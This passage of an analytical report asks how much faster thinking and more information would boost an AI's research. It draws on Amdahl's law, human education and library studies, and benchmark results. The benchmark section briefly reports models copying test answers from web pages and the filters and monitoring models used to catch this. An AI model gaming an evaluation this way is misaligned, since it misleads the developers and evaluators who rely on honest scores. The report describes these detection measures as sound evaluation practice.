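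He roughly estimates how much more depth a computer can have. If people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, the longest possible conversation would contain about a trillion remarks. An ordinary processor in 2013 could perform about a hundred trillion operations in a single day, one after another. These figures show that computers have a great deal of room for long chains of steps, but not how fast a computer could hold the conversation, because an operation is much smaller than a remark.

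His evidence that science also depends on such chains is more debatable. He notes that Intel did not hire twice as many researchers to produce new chips twice as fast, and suggests that its best future discoveries depended on others that had to come first. He also thinks scientific progress had sped up much less than the number of scientists had grown. But he admits he is judging many fields from a distance, and he blames much of the problem on human institutions, which an AI might not need to copy. A shortage of good researchers, or problems that keep getting harder, could also produce this pattern.

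Yudkowsky uses a chess game to address a related question, whether a crowd can replace one excellent thinker. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played against a team of more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves with advice from strong young players. The team played far better than its members could have individually, but Kasparov still won after four months. Yudkowsky accepts that the game is weaker evidence because Kasparov was reading the team's online discussions as he played.

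A fast mind is therefore more valuable than Tomasik's 10,000 engineers for deep, sequential work, but not for work that divides easily. Yudkowsky still doubts that faster hardware will be a main driver of an intelligence explosion. Processors had gained little serial speed between 2004 and the time he wrote. He expects better algorithms to matter more, partly because the first human-designed AIs will probably use many more steps per thought than they need.

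Tomasik reports Hanson's argument that faster minds would cause a single jump in economic output and wouldn't necessarily raise its growth rate afterwards. Suppose an economy grows by 3 per cent a year and faster thinking suddenly doubles its output. Output would be 2.7 times its original level after 10 years and 3.6 times after 20. If growth had instead risen to 10 per cent a year without a jump, output would be about the same after 10 years, at 2.6 times its original level, but much higher after 20, at 6.7 times.

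Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, accepts that most new technologies produce a one-time gain of this kind, but suggests that advanced AI might be an exception. It could enormously increase research into further technologies, so each gain could help produce the next. If that research included making AI faster again, a series of jumps would follow. Hanson's argument therefore works well against forecasts that rely on one speed-up, but less well against forecasts that AI will keep producing more. Tomasik adds that even a single jump could be large enough to change the balance of power between people and machines.

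### The limit set by whatever does not speed up

Most projects include some work that faster thinking doesn't shorten, such as growing cells or waiting for a delivery. Amdahl's law, a rule that computer engineers use to work out the benefit of speeding up one part of a task, also applies here. Let f be the share of the original time spent thinking, and s the number of times faster the thinking becomes. Then:

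overall gain = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

If a project lasts 100 days, with 80 days of thinking and 20 of waiting, f is 0.8. Making the thinking 10 times faster cuts the 80 days to 8, so the project takes 28 days and goes 3.6 times faster. At 100 times the speed, the thinking takes 0.8 days, the project takes 20.8 days, and the gain is 4.8. Even a mind that thought infinitely fast would have to wait 20 days, so the gain can never be more than 5.

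| Share of time spent thinking | Gain at 10× speed | Gain at 100× | Gain at 1,000× | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |

Once an AI thinks very fast, the share of a project that is thinking affects how long the project takes far more than further gains in speed do. A forecast that an AI will think a million times faster is therefore little help in predicting how fast it will finish a project, unless the project is almost entirely thinking.

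Fields differ in how much of their research consists of thinking. Yudkowsky puts theoretical mathematics at one extreme, where nearly all of the work is thinking, and particle physics and parts of astronomy at the other, where researchers schedule every minute on an accelerator or telescope. He writes that doubling the speed of every astronomer's thoughts might only leave them twice as frustrated about telescope time. He infers that most other research depends more on thinking than on equipment, because most laboratories shut down at night so that the researchers can sleep. This shows that those laboratories are limited by people, but they may need people's hands as much as their thoughts, and faster thinking would not speed up the manual work.

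The formula also assumes that the AI does the project the same way a person would, only faster. It may finish sooner by thinking more to avoid some of the waiting. In the 100-day project, suppose the AI thinks ten times as much as a person would, at 100 times the speed, so that its thinking takes 8 days. If the extra planning lets it skip half of the waiting, the project takes 18 days and the gain is 5.6, above the supposed maximum of 5. How often extra thinking can replace waiting depends on the field, and the formula doesn't account for it.

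A fast mind would experience the same limit as boredom. At 1,000 times human speed, a one-day experiment lasts 2.7 subjective years, and a three-day wait for an email lasts more than eight. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* explores this using a sealed room from a Japanese cartoon, in which a year passes for every day outside. The essay finds surprisingly few good uses for the room. Researchers inside could not order a missing part or ask an outsider to check their approach, and they would age a year on every visit. Even if they could use the internet, a page that loaded in one second of outside time would take more than six minutes inside.

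The essay then explains that a fast digital mind would be much better off because it could stay in contact with the world, would not age, and could rely on outside power stations and factories. It could also work on something else while it waited, or slow itself down. In the example with 80 per cent thinking and 100-fold speed, the AI needs only 0.8 days of thought for a project that lasts 20.8 days. With 26 sets of equipment, it could run 26 such projects side by side and finish them all in the time one takes. This would greatly increase the amount of work done, but it doesn't help much when each project depends on the result of the last one.

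Redesigning an AI is also this kind of project, because a designer who thinks faster must still wait for chips and models to be tested, and computing power for experiments is still scarce.

### Getting hold of the information

A model that reads quickly can still spend a lot of time waiting for pages to arrive. The model in the earlier example would read an average Wikipedia article in about a tenth of a second. If it fetched articles one at a time and each took a second to arrive, fetching all of them would take 81 days, about ten times as long as reading them. If the site allowed only one request every ten seconds, fetching them would take more than two years. Using 1,000 copies of the model would not help if the site counted them as one visitor. Wikipedia avoids this problem by letting anyone download its whole text in bulk, but most websites do not offer this.

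Sending requests faster also wouldn't get the AI past a paywall. To read many journals and books, it would have to pay, get a licence or persuade someone to give it access. Other sites are free for people to read but try to keep out AI crawlers, the programs that collect pages for AI companies. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit AI training data, found in 2024 that website owners had fully restricted about 5 per cent of the text in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and over a quarter of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources. These restrictions are usually instructions in a file that a crawler can ignore, but site owners can also block crawlers outright. In 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

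A lot of useful information isn't on any public website. Companies keep their design records and failed tests private, and skilled workers know many things that nobody has written down. Even published research is often incomplete. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* gives the example of a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier studies. The earlier papers often leave out the exact numbers it needs, so somebody has to write to their authors and wait for a reply.

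An AI can't look up facts that nobody has measured. If a chemist made a new compound last week, no document records what ten years of exposure does to the human liver. An AI might predict the effect well from similar compounds, but people would still want to check the prediction before relying on it.

It is also unclear how much public text remains for a human-level AI to discover. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the stock of public human text was equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens of training data, with a likely range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes very low-quality text and allows for using some text more than once. One copy reading 10,000 tokens a second would take about 950 years to read that many. Splitting the text between them, 1,000 copies would take almost a year, and 100,000 copies three or four days. Reading everything in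 the days or weeks of the scenario is therefore possible, but only with a very large number of copies and the chips to run them.

Developers have already used a noticeable part of this stock. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, about 5 per cent of Epoch's central estimate. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion in 2025, some of which came from other AI models. That is about 12 per cent of the central estimate, or anywhere from about 4 to 36 per cent across Epoch's range. Several leading companies don't publish their figures, so their newest models may have used considerably more. Epoch projected that developers would use up the whole stock between 2026 and 2032 if the trends at the time continued.

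A human-level AI might still have most of the public text left to learn from, or almost none. Developers try to choose the most useful text first, which suggests that the rest is less useful per page. A large gain from reading would probably have to come more from private records and a better understanding of familiar texts than from unread public text.

### Thought without experiment

In a 2008 post, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, made a broader argument against rapid gains. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to the post, quotes him at length. Kelly used the word "thinkism" for the belief that a sufficiently intelligent mind can solve problems just by thinking about them. He argued that no intelligence could work out how the human body functions only by reading and contemplating all the existing scientific literature, because somebody also has to run experiments.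 "Thinking is only part of science; maybe even a small part," he wrote.

Kelly's examples are processes that run at their own speed. Scientists can't make a cell's metabolism go faster by hurrying. Physicists have to build a collider to find out what happens to subatomic particles, and Kelly thought that even physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new without one. Computer simulations can run quickly, but scientists have to test them against the real thing, which takes calendar time. Kelly expected AI to speed up science and to ask questions that no person would ask, but he objected to the idea of instant discoveries in the first hours, days or even the first year.

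*Think Twice* replies that people often have the information they need long before they draw the right conclusion. The ancient Greeks and Romans could have made hot-air balloons, but the first famous flight was in 1783. People had lenses for more than two thousand years before they made microscopes good enough to discover cells. A cleverer mind might have seen these possibilities much sooner, and today's literature may already contain the information needed for similar discoveries.

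These cases make it likely that some discoveries are waiting to be made, but they don't show how many. They are also easy to find in hindsight, because we now know which pieces belonged together. At the time, the right combination was one of a great many, most of which would have produced nothing useful. An inventor who had thought of the balloon would still have had to find a suitable fabric and try it out.

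The reply also includes an example of how little information recognition can require. In one study, half of the participants recognised Napoleon in a portrait of only six by seven pixels, which contains about 168 bits of information. But they had seen Napoleon before, and someone who knows 1,000 famous faces needs only about 10 bits to pick out one of them. The portrait would have contained far too little information to show them what a stranger looked like. Similarly, a mind with a lot of knowledge can choose between known explanations on very little evidence, but it may need much more to discover a new one.

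A more modern example comes from research on proteins, which fold into complicated shapes. Laboratories have traditionally worked out these shapes one at a time by slow and expensive methods. In 2020 the AI company DeepMind showed that its program AlphaFold could predict many of them about as accurately as experiments could. This counts against Kelly, because the program got a great deal of new information out of existing data, but it also supports him, because that data consisted of well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had spent about five decades measuring.

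In 2013, Yudkowsky used protein structure prediction to argue that physical limits might not hold an AI back for long. He suggested that a mind able to solve protein structure by thought alone would probably soon be able to design molecular machines and use them to act on the world much faster. Protein prediction has improved enormously since then, but it has not led to such machines. This is only weak evidence against him, because he was imagining a far more capable AI that would use the predictions itself.

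*Think Twice* lists four ways to speed up experiments. Scientists can make each one faster, learn more from it, run many in parallel, or choose better ones. Laboratories already use robots to test large numbers of chemicals at the same time. The paper also supposes, without measurements, that a superior intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would learn from a thousand. Its historical example suggests a smaller gain. Governments spent heavily on research in the Second World War, and scientists produced radar, jet aircraft and nuclear weapons within about six years. The paper's rough guess is that innovation was three or four times faster than before the war.

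Running experiments in parallel helps only when they don't depend on one another. If a chemist can plan 1,000 one-day experiments in advance, enough robots could finish them in a day. But if each result determines the next experiment, they take almost three years, however many robots there are. Greater intelligence would help most by choosing better experiments, which could shorten that sequence. An AI that needed only 50 of the experiments, for example, would finish in 50 days.

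Some research takes a long time because the question is about what happens over a long time. To find out whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years, researchers have to follow patients for five years or find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the result. They can know that the sign is reliable only if someone has already compared it with patients' long-term outcomes. An AI might find such a sign in old medical records within an afternoon, if the hospitals had measured it and would share the records.

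## Studies of people given more information

Some people have had far more schooling or better libraries than others much like them. Comparing the two groups is the closest substitute for observing a human-level mind before and after it gets more to read.

Psychologists often divide the abilities that intelligence tests measure into fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems, and crystallized intelligence, the ability to use what one has learned. In a typical fluid test, a person has to work out which shape completes a pattern in a grid of abstract shapes, while in a typical crystallized test they have to say what a word means. Fluid intelligence is close to what the sceptic means by intelligence, so the sceptic would expect extra information to raise crystallized scores but do little for fluid ones.

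The tests don't separate the two perfectly. Someone who has seen similar puzzles knows to check whether a shape rotates from one square to the next, which is knowledge. Fluid tests measure how well people solve problems in a few minutes, not how quickly they pick up a new skill over weeks, so they cover only part of what Chollet means by intelligence.

### Schooling and test scores

More able children tend to stay in school longer, so the extra schooling may explain little of why graduates score higher on intelligence tests. In *How much does education improve intelligence?*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) combined 28 studies that deal with this problem in one of three ways, covering 615,812 people in total.

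Some studies use a change in the law. When Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, its districts made the change at different times, so boys of the same age got different amounts of school depending on where they lived. Their later scores on a military test suggested that each extra year of school raised IQ by about 3.7 points. Other studies use the birthday cutoff for starting school, which can put children born a few weeks apart a whole school year apart. If their scores differ by much more than a few weeks of growing up would explain, the extra school is the likely reason. The remaining studies compare adults who had similar scores when young but then stayed in education for different lengths of time.

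The table gives the average gain for one extra year of education. The average IQ score is 100, and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

| Basis of comparison | People | Average age at later test | Gain, all tests | Gain, fluid tests | Gain, crystallized tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar earlier score | 51,645 | 63 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Change in the law | 456,963 | 48 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
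| Birthday cutoff | 107,204 | 10 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 5.4 |

Fluid scores rose in all three kinds of study, though they should have barely moved if school added only knowledge. This counts against the sceptical view that more information never improves thinking. The differences between fluid and crystallized gains in the second and third rows are small enough to be chance, and the crystallized figure in the first row comes from a single test.

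But school provides more than information. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob mention that it may also train abstract reasoning, concentration and self-control. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, a review, suggests that school may demand more of people's memory and reasoning than the jobs they would otherwise have had. Someone who got the same textbooks without the teachers, exercises and exams might well gain less. Some of the gain comes from schools teaching material that is on the tests. In the birthday-cutoff studies, a year of school added 6.2 points on tests of school subjects such as reading and arithmetic, but 3.8 on other tests.

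The gains look smaller later in education. The birthday-cutoff studies mostly involve young children, the changes in the law kept teenagers at school, and the first row includes people who went on to university. This fits Hanson's remark that schools teach the most valuable concepts first, but the three kinds of study differ in many other ways, so the pattern may have another cause. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study of whether the gains from successive years add up, and thought they might eventually level off.

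The smallest gain, 1.2 points, is the most relevant to an AI that already matches a capable adult, and it may be an overestimate. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* argues that errors in the earlier test inflate it. Suppose two pupils both score 110 at age 11, but one had a bad day and would normally score 115, while the other had a good day and would normally score 105. The first is more likely to go to university. If both later score at their usual levels, the 10-point gap between them will look like a benefit of university, though university did not cause it.

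### General ability or particular skills

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the statistical factor behind this overlap *g*, or general ability. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not reliably say whether education raises *g*, because nearly all their studies reported scores on separate tests.

Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, had looked at this directly in a group of 1,091 people in Scotland. Most had taken an intelligence test at age 11, in 1947, and they took ten different tests at about 70. If school had raised *g*, people with more schooling should have done better on all ten tests, by more on those that follow *g* closely and by less on the others. The researchers compared three statistical models:

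- In the first, schooling raises *g*, which then raises every score.
- In the second, it raises *g* and gives a further boost to particular tests.
- In the third, it improves only particular tests and leaves *g* alone.

The third model fitted best. It scored 9.9 points lower than the second and 19.1 lower than the first on a standard measure that penalises complicated models, where lower is better. All three fitted the data fairly well, so the result makes a gain in *g* less likely but doesn't rule it out.

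This gives the sceptic some support, but the skills were quite varied. In the best model, more schooling went with higher scores on seven of the ten tests. The strongest link was with remembering a story, where each extra year went with roughly 2 more points on an IQ scale. The seven also included a puzzle test with missing patterns, so the benefit wasn't confined to facts. The three tests with no clear link all required people to hold information in mind and often rearrange it, for example by repeating a list of digits backwards.

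In the Scottish study, almost 60 years passed between the childhood test and the later ones, and a general gain could have faded in that time. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, tested 6,567 children aged 9 to 11 and separated the effect of school from the effect of age. Schooling improved fluid intelligence, crystallized intelligence and working memory, the ability to hold information in mind. Working memory had shown no clear link to schooling in the Scottish study. The difference may come from the children's age, the tests or the method. School seems to improve a fairly wide range of skills by a few points a year, but it is unclear whether a deeper general ability improves with them.

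### Access to knowledge and later invention

An intelligence test leaves out what people can do with a library. Economists have measured this by counting patents.

Before the internet, American inventors who wanted to read complete patents had to visit the Patent Office near Washington or a patent library. There were 20 of these libraries in 1975, and over the next two decades the office added more until every state had at least one. Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021), in *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, compared patenting within 15 miles of 45 of the new patent libraries with patenting around 267 other libraries in the same states that held government documents but no patent collection. In their preferred estimate, patenting near the new libraries rose by 18 per cent relative to the comparison areas over the next five years, or about 3.2 extra patents a year for every 100,000 people.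 Their other estimates range from 8 to 20 per cent.

It is unlikely that the libraries opened in places where invention was about to increase anyway. Patenting had followed similar paths around both groups of libraries in the five years before. Honolulu got its patent library before San Francisco. The Patent Office was supposed to accept the first qualified library to apply in each state, and some librarians said they had applied partly because of the yearly training sessions in Washington.

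The extra patents also look like the result of reading. The increase was largest in chemistry, where patents contain especially useful detail. It came mainly from patents with words that were new to the area but already in use elsewhere in the country. In an earlier version of the paper, Furman and colleagues (2018) reported that the advantage disappeared after the internet arrived, which makes sense if the advantage came from access that other places lacked. A human-level AI that goes online today would not have that advantage, because everyone else can read the same patents.

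Berkes and Nencka (2019), in *‘Novel’ Ideas*, studied the more than 1,500 public libraries that the industrialist Andrew Carnegie paid for across the United States, mostly in the early twentieth century. They compared towns that built a library with towns that qualified, applied and received preliminary approval, but then turned the money down. *Knowledge Access*, another version of the study, reports that patenting rose by 7 to 11 per cent in the towns with new libraries over the next 20 years. The comparison is a good one because both groups of towns had wanted a library and met Carnegie's conditions, but the towns that refused may have differed in other ways, such as their willingness to pay for the upkeep. The study also suggests that people may have benefited from meeting each other at the library, apart from any benefit they got from the books.

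Both studies fit the definition of intelligence as success at goals better than they fit efficient learning. A town with a library produced more inventions, but its inventors may have been no better at thinking than before. Furman and colleagues found no fall in the quality of patents, so the extra patents weren't trivial.

Thompson and Hanley (2017), in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, ran a randomised experiment, which gives stronger evidence about cause. They paid doctoral students to write 43 articles on graduate-level chemistry topics that Wikipedia did not yet cover. They uploaded about half, chosen at random, and held back the rest. They measured how closely the wording of new chemistry papers matched each group of articles.

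New papers became more similar to the uploaded articles, relative to the ones held back. The average change was small, about 2 per cent of the original similarity, but it was concentrated in papers on closely related subjects. From this, Thompson and Hanley roughly estimate that each Wikipedia article influenced about 250 journal papers to some extent. The effect was largest in the introductions, where chemists explain the background to their work, and less than half as large in the methods sections. However, the experiment covered only papers published within about nine months, and many of those chemists had probably chosen their methods before the articles went up.

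The students wrote about material that was already in textbooks and university courses. Making it easier to find still changed what professional chemists wrote, so people evidently leave a good deal of useful published knowledge unused. This supports the forecaster's case. But the experiment doesn't show that the chemists made better discoveries. Papers that seemed to draw on the Wikipedia articles were cited about as often as the others.

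### How a machine reader would differ

No person in these studies could read at machine speed, remember everything they read or be in two places at once. An AI might do all three, so the results are difficult to apply to AI.

A new patent library had to hold all of the more than one million American patents from the previous 20 years. A person who spent half an hour on each, eight hours a day, would take about 170 years to read a million. So the 18 per cent increase came from inventors who had read a tiny fraction of the collection. An AI that read all of it might gain far more. But the libraries also had indexes and trained staff, and if these led inventors to the few patents that mattered to them, reading the rest might add little. The study doesn't show which is true.

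Memory probably matters more for the research on schooling. Students forget much of what they learn, so the gains in their test scores reflect only what they retained, sometimes for decades. A machine that forgot nothing could end up knowing many more facts and methods. It is less clear whether it would also get better at solving new problems, because the skills that school improves may come from practice as much as from remembered material.

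Copying makes an AI more like a town than like a single inventor, since the extra patents came from many people reading different things.

A forecaster can't account for these differences by multiplying the human results. If an AI fitted 1,000 years of study into a week and gained 1.2 IQ points for each year, its IQ would rise by 1,200 points, which is meaningless because an IQ score only ranks a person against other people. The studies also compare people whose education differs by a few years at most, so they don't show the effect of 1,000 years of study.

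### Novices with an AI in the laboratory

Current AI models have already been trained on a great deal of text, and one trial tested how much this helps people with physical work. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through five biology tasks (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). The participants worked alone, with safety training but no instructions for the tasks. All of them could use ordinary internet resources, and one randomly assigned group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

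Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). So few people finished that the difference could easily be chance. In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have had no effect or even reduced success. There were some signs of a modest benefit, as the AI group generally got further through each task and succeeded at one of them about six days sooner.

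This is a weak result for models that had outscored experts on written tests of biology and laboratory troubleshooting. It is probably partly because the participants lacked practical skills, such as handling equipment precisely and keeping samples clean, which are hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show people how to move their hands.

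The models also gave bad advice. In one task they often recommended the wrong materials, so although the AI group placed its first orders sooner, it was no more likely to order the right things. Models have improved considerably since mid-2025 and might now avoid many of these mistakes, so a new trial could give a different result. Better advice would be less help to a participant with unsteady hands. An AI directing experienced technicians would avoid much of that difficulty, but it would still need them, or cameras and instruments, to find out what had gone wrong at the bench.

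## Tests of AI models with and without web access

A year of reading changes a person's brain, so studies of people can't completely separate better information from better thinking. Researchers can keep a trained language model's neural network unchanged while they ask it the same questions without web access and then with it, so a higher score the second time can't come from a better neural network.

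Higher scores in tests with web access can also come from running code, because developers usually switch on several tools at once, which let the model run code as well as search. For example, a model that can run code can count exactly how many ways there are to cover a chessboard with dominoes, without looking anything up. Testers could separate the two effects with four runs (no tools, search only, code only, and both), but developers mostly publish only the first and last.

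A model with web access may also find the test's answers. People repost and discuss well-known tests all over the web, and a model that copies an answer gets credit without solving the problem.

### Scores on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects. Its writers wanted questions that are hard even for specialists and that a quick search won't answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives scores for three of the company's models. A web page titled *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, and LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* quotes the results that the Chinese company DeepSeek published for its own model.

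| Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7 | 60.0 | 17.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.3 | 64.7 | 8.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.5 | 63.9 | 7.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 |

Tools raised each Claude model's score by about eight points. With them, Opus 5 answered roughly 210 more questions correctly but still got about 880 wrong. Probably no single person could match even its score without tools, so the model's breadth was already superhuman.

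Tools raised scores slightly more than one upgrade did, so Opus 4.8 with tools scored a little higher than Opus 5 without them. Opus 5 scored 6.5 points higher than Opus 4.8 when neither had tools, and 6.8 points higher when both did. But the gains from successive upgrades add up, while a developer can switch on the tools only once. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, scored 53.0 per cent with tools, and by July Opus 5 scored 11.7 points higher, also with tools. The test conditions weren't identical, but Opus 4.6 was allowed more text, with a limit of 3 million tokens per question compared with 1 million for Opus 5.

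A new model usually has newer training text as well as a new design, so the comparison can't show how much of the 11.7 points came from better methods and how much from more training text.

DeepSeek's model gained about twice as much from tools as the others did. It trailed Opus 5 by 13.6 points without tools and by 4.7 with them. Fairly good reasoning combined with less knowledge could explain this, because searching fills in missing facts. But DeepSeek's model card doesn't describe the tools, so the larger gain may partly reflect better tools or weaker checks against copied answers.

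### Keeping the answers out of the search results

Anthropic blocks web addresses that contain any of more than 50 patterns. Some patterns cover whole sites, such as Hugging Face, where people share AI datasets, and the homework site Course Hero. Others cover a single discussion thread or research paper. A blocklist stops only known leaks, so a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the record of every run and flags cases where Opus 5 seems to have taken an answer from a page about the exam. Anthropic marks the answers in confirmed cases as wrong.

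These checks miss some copying. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, an improved check found three more cases after publication, and the company lowered the model's score from 53.1 to 53.0 per cent. It made a similar correction on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, where the new check flagged 11 questions that a team of copies of the model had answered in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the team still got eight right, so it could find most of the answers by proper research.

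Corrections this small don't cast doubt on a gain of eight points, but an unfiltered search can be much more misleading. *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (Lyu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model with 8 billion weights, on several standard exams. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten-choice questions in 14 subjects, the model scored 39.8 per cent alone and 46.4 with Google Search. When the researchers deleted every search-result paragraph that shared 13 words in a row with the question, the score fell to 42.8, erasing more than half of the apparent gain.

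Some of the deleted paragraphs may have been legitimate, such as a textbook passage that uses the same standard wording as the question, so the true effect of leaked answers could be smaller. A score with web access still means little until somebody has checked for leaked answers.

### Reading when the documents are supplied

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by taking the model off the web and giving it the documents directly. Ying, Wang, Peng and colleagues did this with a benchmark called DeR2, described in *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026). They recruited 81 doctoral students to write questions based on theoretical research papers from 2023 to 2025. For each question, the writer listed the concepts needed to solve it, such as theorems and formulas, and chose documents that explained them. The writer then added distractors, documents on the same topic that contained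 none of the needed concepts. No document could contain the answer.

The writers also tried each question on an AI model without internet access. They kept a question only if the model failed three times without the concepts and then succeeded once or twice in three attempts with them. Questions in the finished benchmark come with an average of 6.5 documents.

Ying and colleagues tested 14 models in four conditions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with three of the models as examples.

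| Material given with the question | Average of 14 models | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 65.8 | 64.2 | 49.3 |
| Relevant documents and distractors | 51.2 | 71.1 | 53.7 | 40.0 |
| Relevant documents only | 62.9 | 71.4 | 68.3 | 52.0 |
| List of needed concepts | 75.4 | 83.8 | 80.9 | 72.4 |

With the full set of documents, 12 of the 14 models scored lower than they did with no documents. Some of the drops were tiny, but Gemini 3 Pro's score fell by more than ten points, even though the documents contained everything it needed. Ying and colleagues think that documents often lead a model to abandon a line of reasoning that would have worked, without building a sound new one from what it reads.

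Truncation may explain part of the fall. Some models couldn't take in all the documents, so the researchers shortened long text to 30,000 characters by cutting out the middle. If that limit applied to the whole set together, adding distractors would also have pushed out relevant material. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each gained more than five points from the full set, so the distractors don't harm every model.

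All 14 models improved when given only the relevant documents, by 7 points on average. The list of concepts raised the average by 19.5 points. Since the weights never changed, this is good evidence that the right concept can make a mind much better at a hard problem, as algebra can for a person. But documents explaining the same concepts provided only about a third of that benefit, because the models often read the right paper without picking out what mattered in it. The list came from someone who had already worked through the solution, while an AI reading on its own would have to pick out the concepts itself.

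Even with the list, the models failed on about a quarter of the questions. Sometimes they named the correct theorem but, instead of carrying out its steps, used a familiar method that didn't fit. Their scores also dropped as the number of concepts in a question increased. Some failures were inevitable, because the writers had discarded questions that a model could always solve once it had the concepts. The failure rate is therefore a poor guide to how models would do on research problems in general, but the failures show that a model can have the necessary knowledge and still not use it correctly.

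The score with no material is surprisingly high, given that a model had supposedly failed to answer these questions without help. The writers screened the questions with the models they happened to use, but the 14 models in the final test could often answer them from what they already knew. For those questions, the documents added little and could still distract the models.

### Simple retrieval on standard exams

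Lyu and colleagues' main experiment had a much more encouraging result. They replaced Google with their own collection of 380 billion words, including filtered web pages, textbooks, research papers and mathematical writing. For each question, software placed the ten most similar passages, each up to 256 words long, in the model's context window. The model could not run code or search again. The researchers removed paragraphs that closely matched the test questions.

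The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the small Llama model and for a larger relative with 70 billion weights.

| Test | 8B, no retrieval | 8B, with retrieval | 70B, no retrieval | 70B, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 60.2 | 66.8 | 74.7 | 78.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 39.8 | 53.1 | 57.8 | 65.4 |
| AGI Eval (school and law exams) | 56.2 | 58.9 | 71.1 | 72.2 |
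| MATH (competition problems) | 46.9 | 55.9 | 72.3 | 77.0 |
| GPQA, physics | 26.7 | 29.4 | 64.2 | 62.0 |
| GPQA, biology | 47.4 | 47.4 | 78.2 | 73.1 |
| GPQA, chemistry | 25.7 | 29.0 | 50.8 | 45.4 |

Lyu and colleagues report the small model's best result on each test as a percentage gain over its original score. The gains were 10 per cent on MMLU, 33 per cent on MMLU-Pro, 7 per cent on AGI Eval, 19 per cent on MATH and 14 per cent on GPQA.

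Scores on MATH rose even though its problems require reasoning more than facts. The most useful single source was mathematical writing, which probably supplied methods and worked examples similar to the problem. These could raise the score without making the model better at new kinds of problems.

Most gains were smaller for the larger model, which already knew more. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions designed to resist web searches, the larger model's score fell in all three subjects. However, QwQ 32B, a model trained to reason, improved from 58.1 to 63.1 per cent on a selected part of GPQA, and from 91 to 94 per cent on a sample of MATH with Google Search.

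These gains are compatible with the losses on DeR2 because the two studies gave models different kinds of text. Lyu and colleagues added a few short passages to questions on subjects that textbooks cover well, while Ying and colleagues added long research papers, some chosen to mislead, to questions at the frontier of current theory. Without the misleading papers, their models gained too. Both studies suggest that models benefit from text that is relevant and easy to apply, but can make mistakes when they have to work out which text that is.

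Lyu and colleagues also showed how much the choice of passages matters. For each question, they used the correct answer to choose the three most helpful passages out of 100. With these passages, the small model averaged 71.2 per cent across MMLU, MMLU-Pro and AGI Eval, compared with 55.0 with no passages and 63.0 with ordinary retrieval. The 70-billion-weight model scored 70.1 with no passages. Well-chosen text therefore made up for an almost ninefold difference in size, at least on exams. No real system could select passages this way, since it would need the answer key, and some of the passages may simply have stated the answer.

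### Finding a solution and producing one

It is often hard to tell whether a model worked out the answer to an exam question or found it. Open problems in mathematics should make this easier, because there is supposedly no existing answer to find.

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. The problems were listed as open on a website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who called the announcement a bad misrepresentation. On his site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that already contained the solutions. Weil deleted his post.

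The search was impressive. GPT-5 found papers that Bloom had missed, even though he knows these problems very well. That is useful in much the same way as an AI recognising a rare disease from scattered case reports. But mathematicians had already solved the problems, and GPT-5 contributed breadth. Somebody who saw only a correct proof beside a problem marked "open" could easily have mistaken that breadth for quality of thought.

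AI systems can also produce new proofs. In January 2026, mathematicians credited AI with solving problem 728 on Bloom's list, after finding no earlier paper with that result. But they found similar results proved by similar methods, so judging how new the proof was took a careful literature search.

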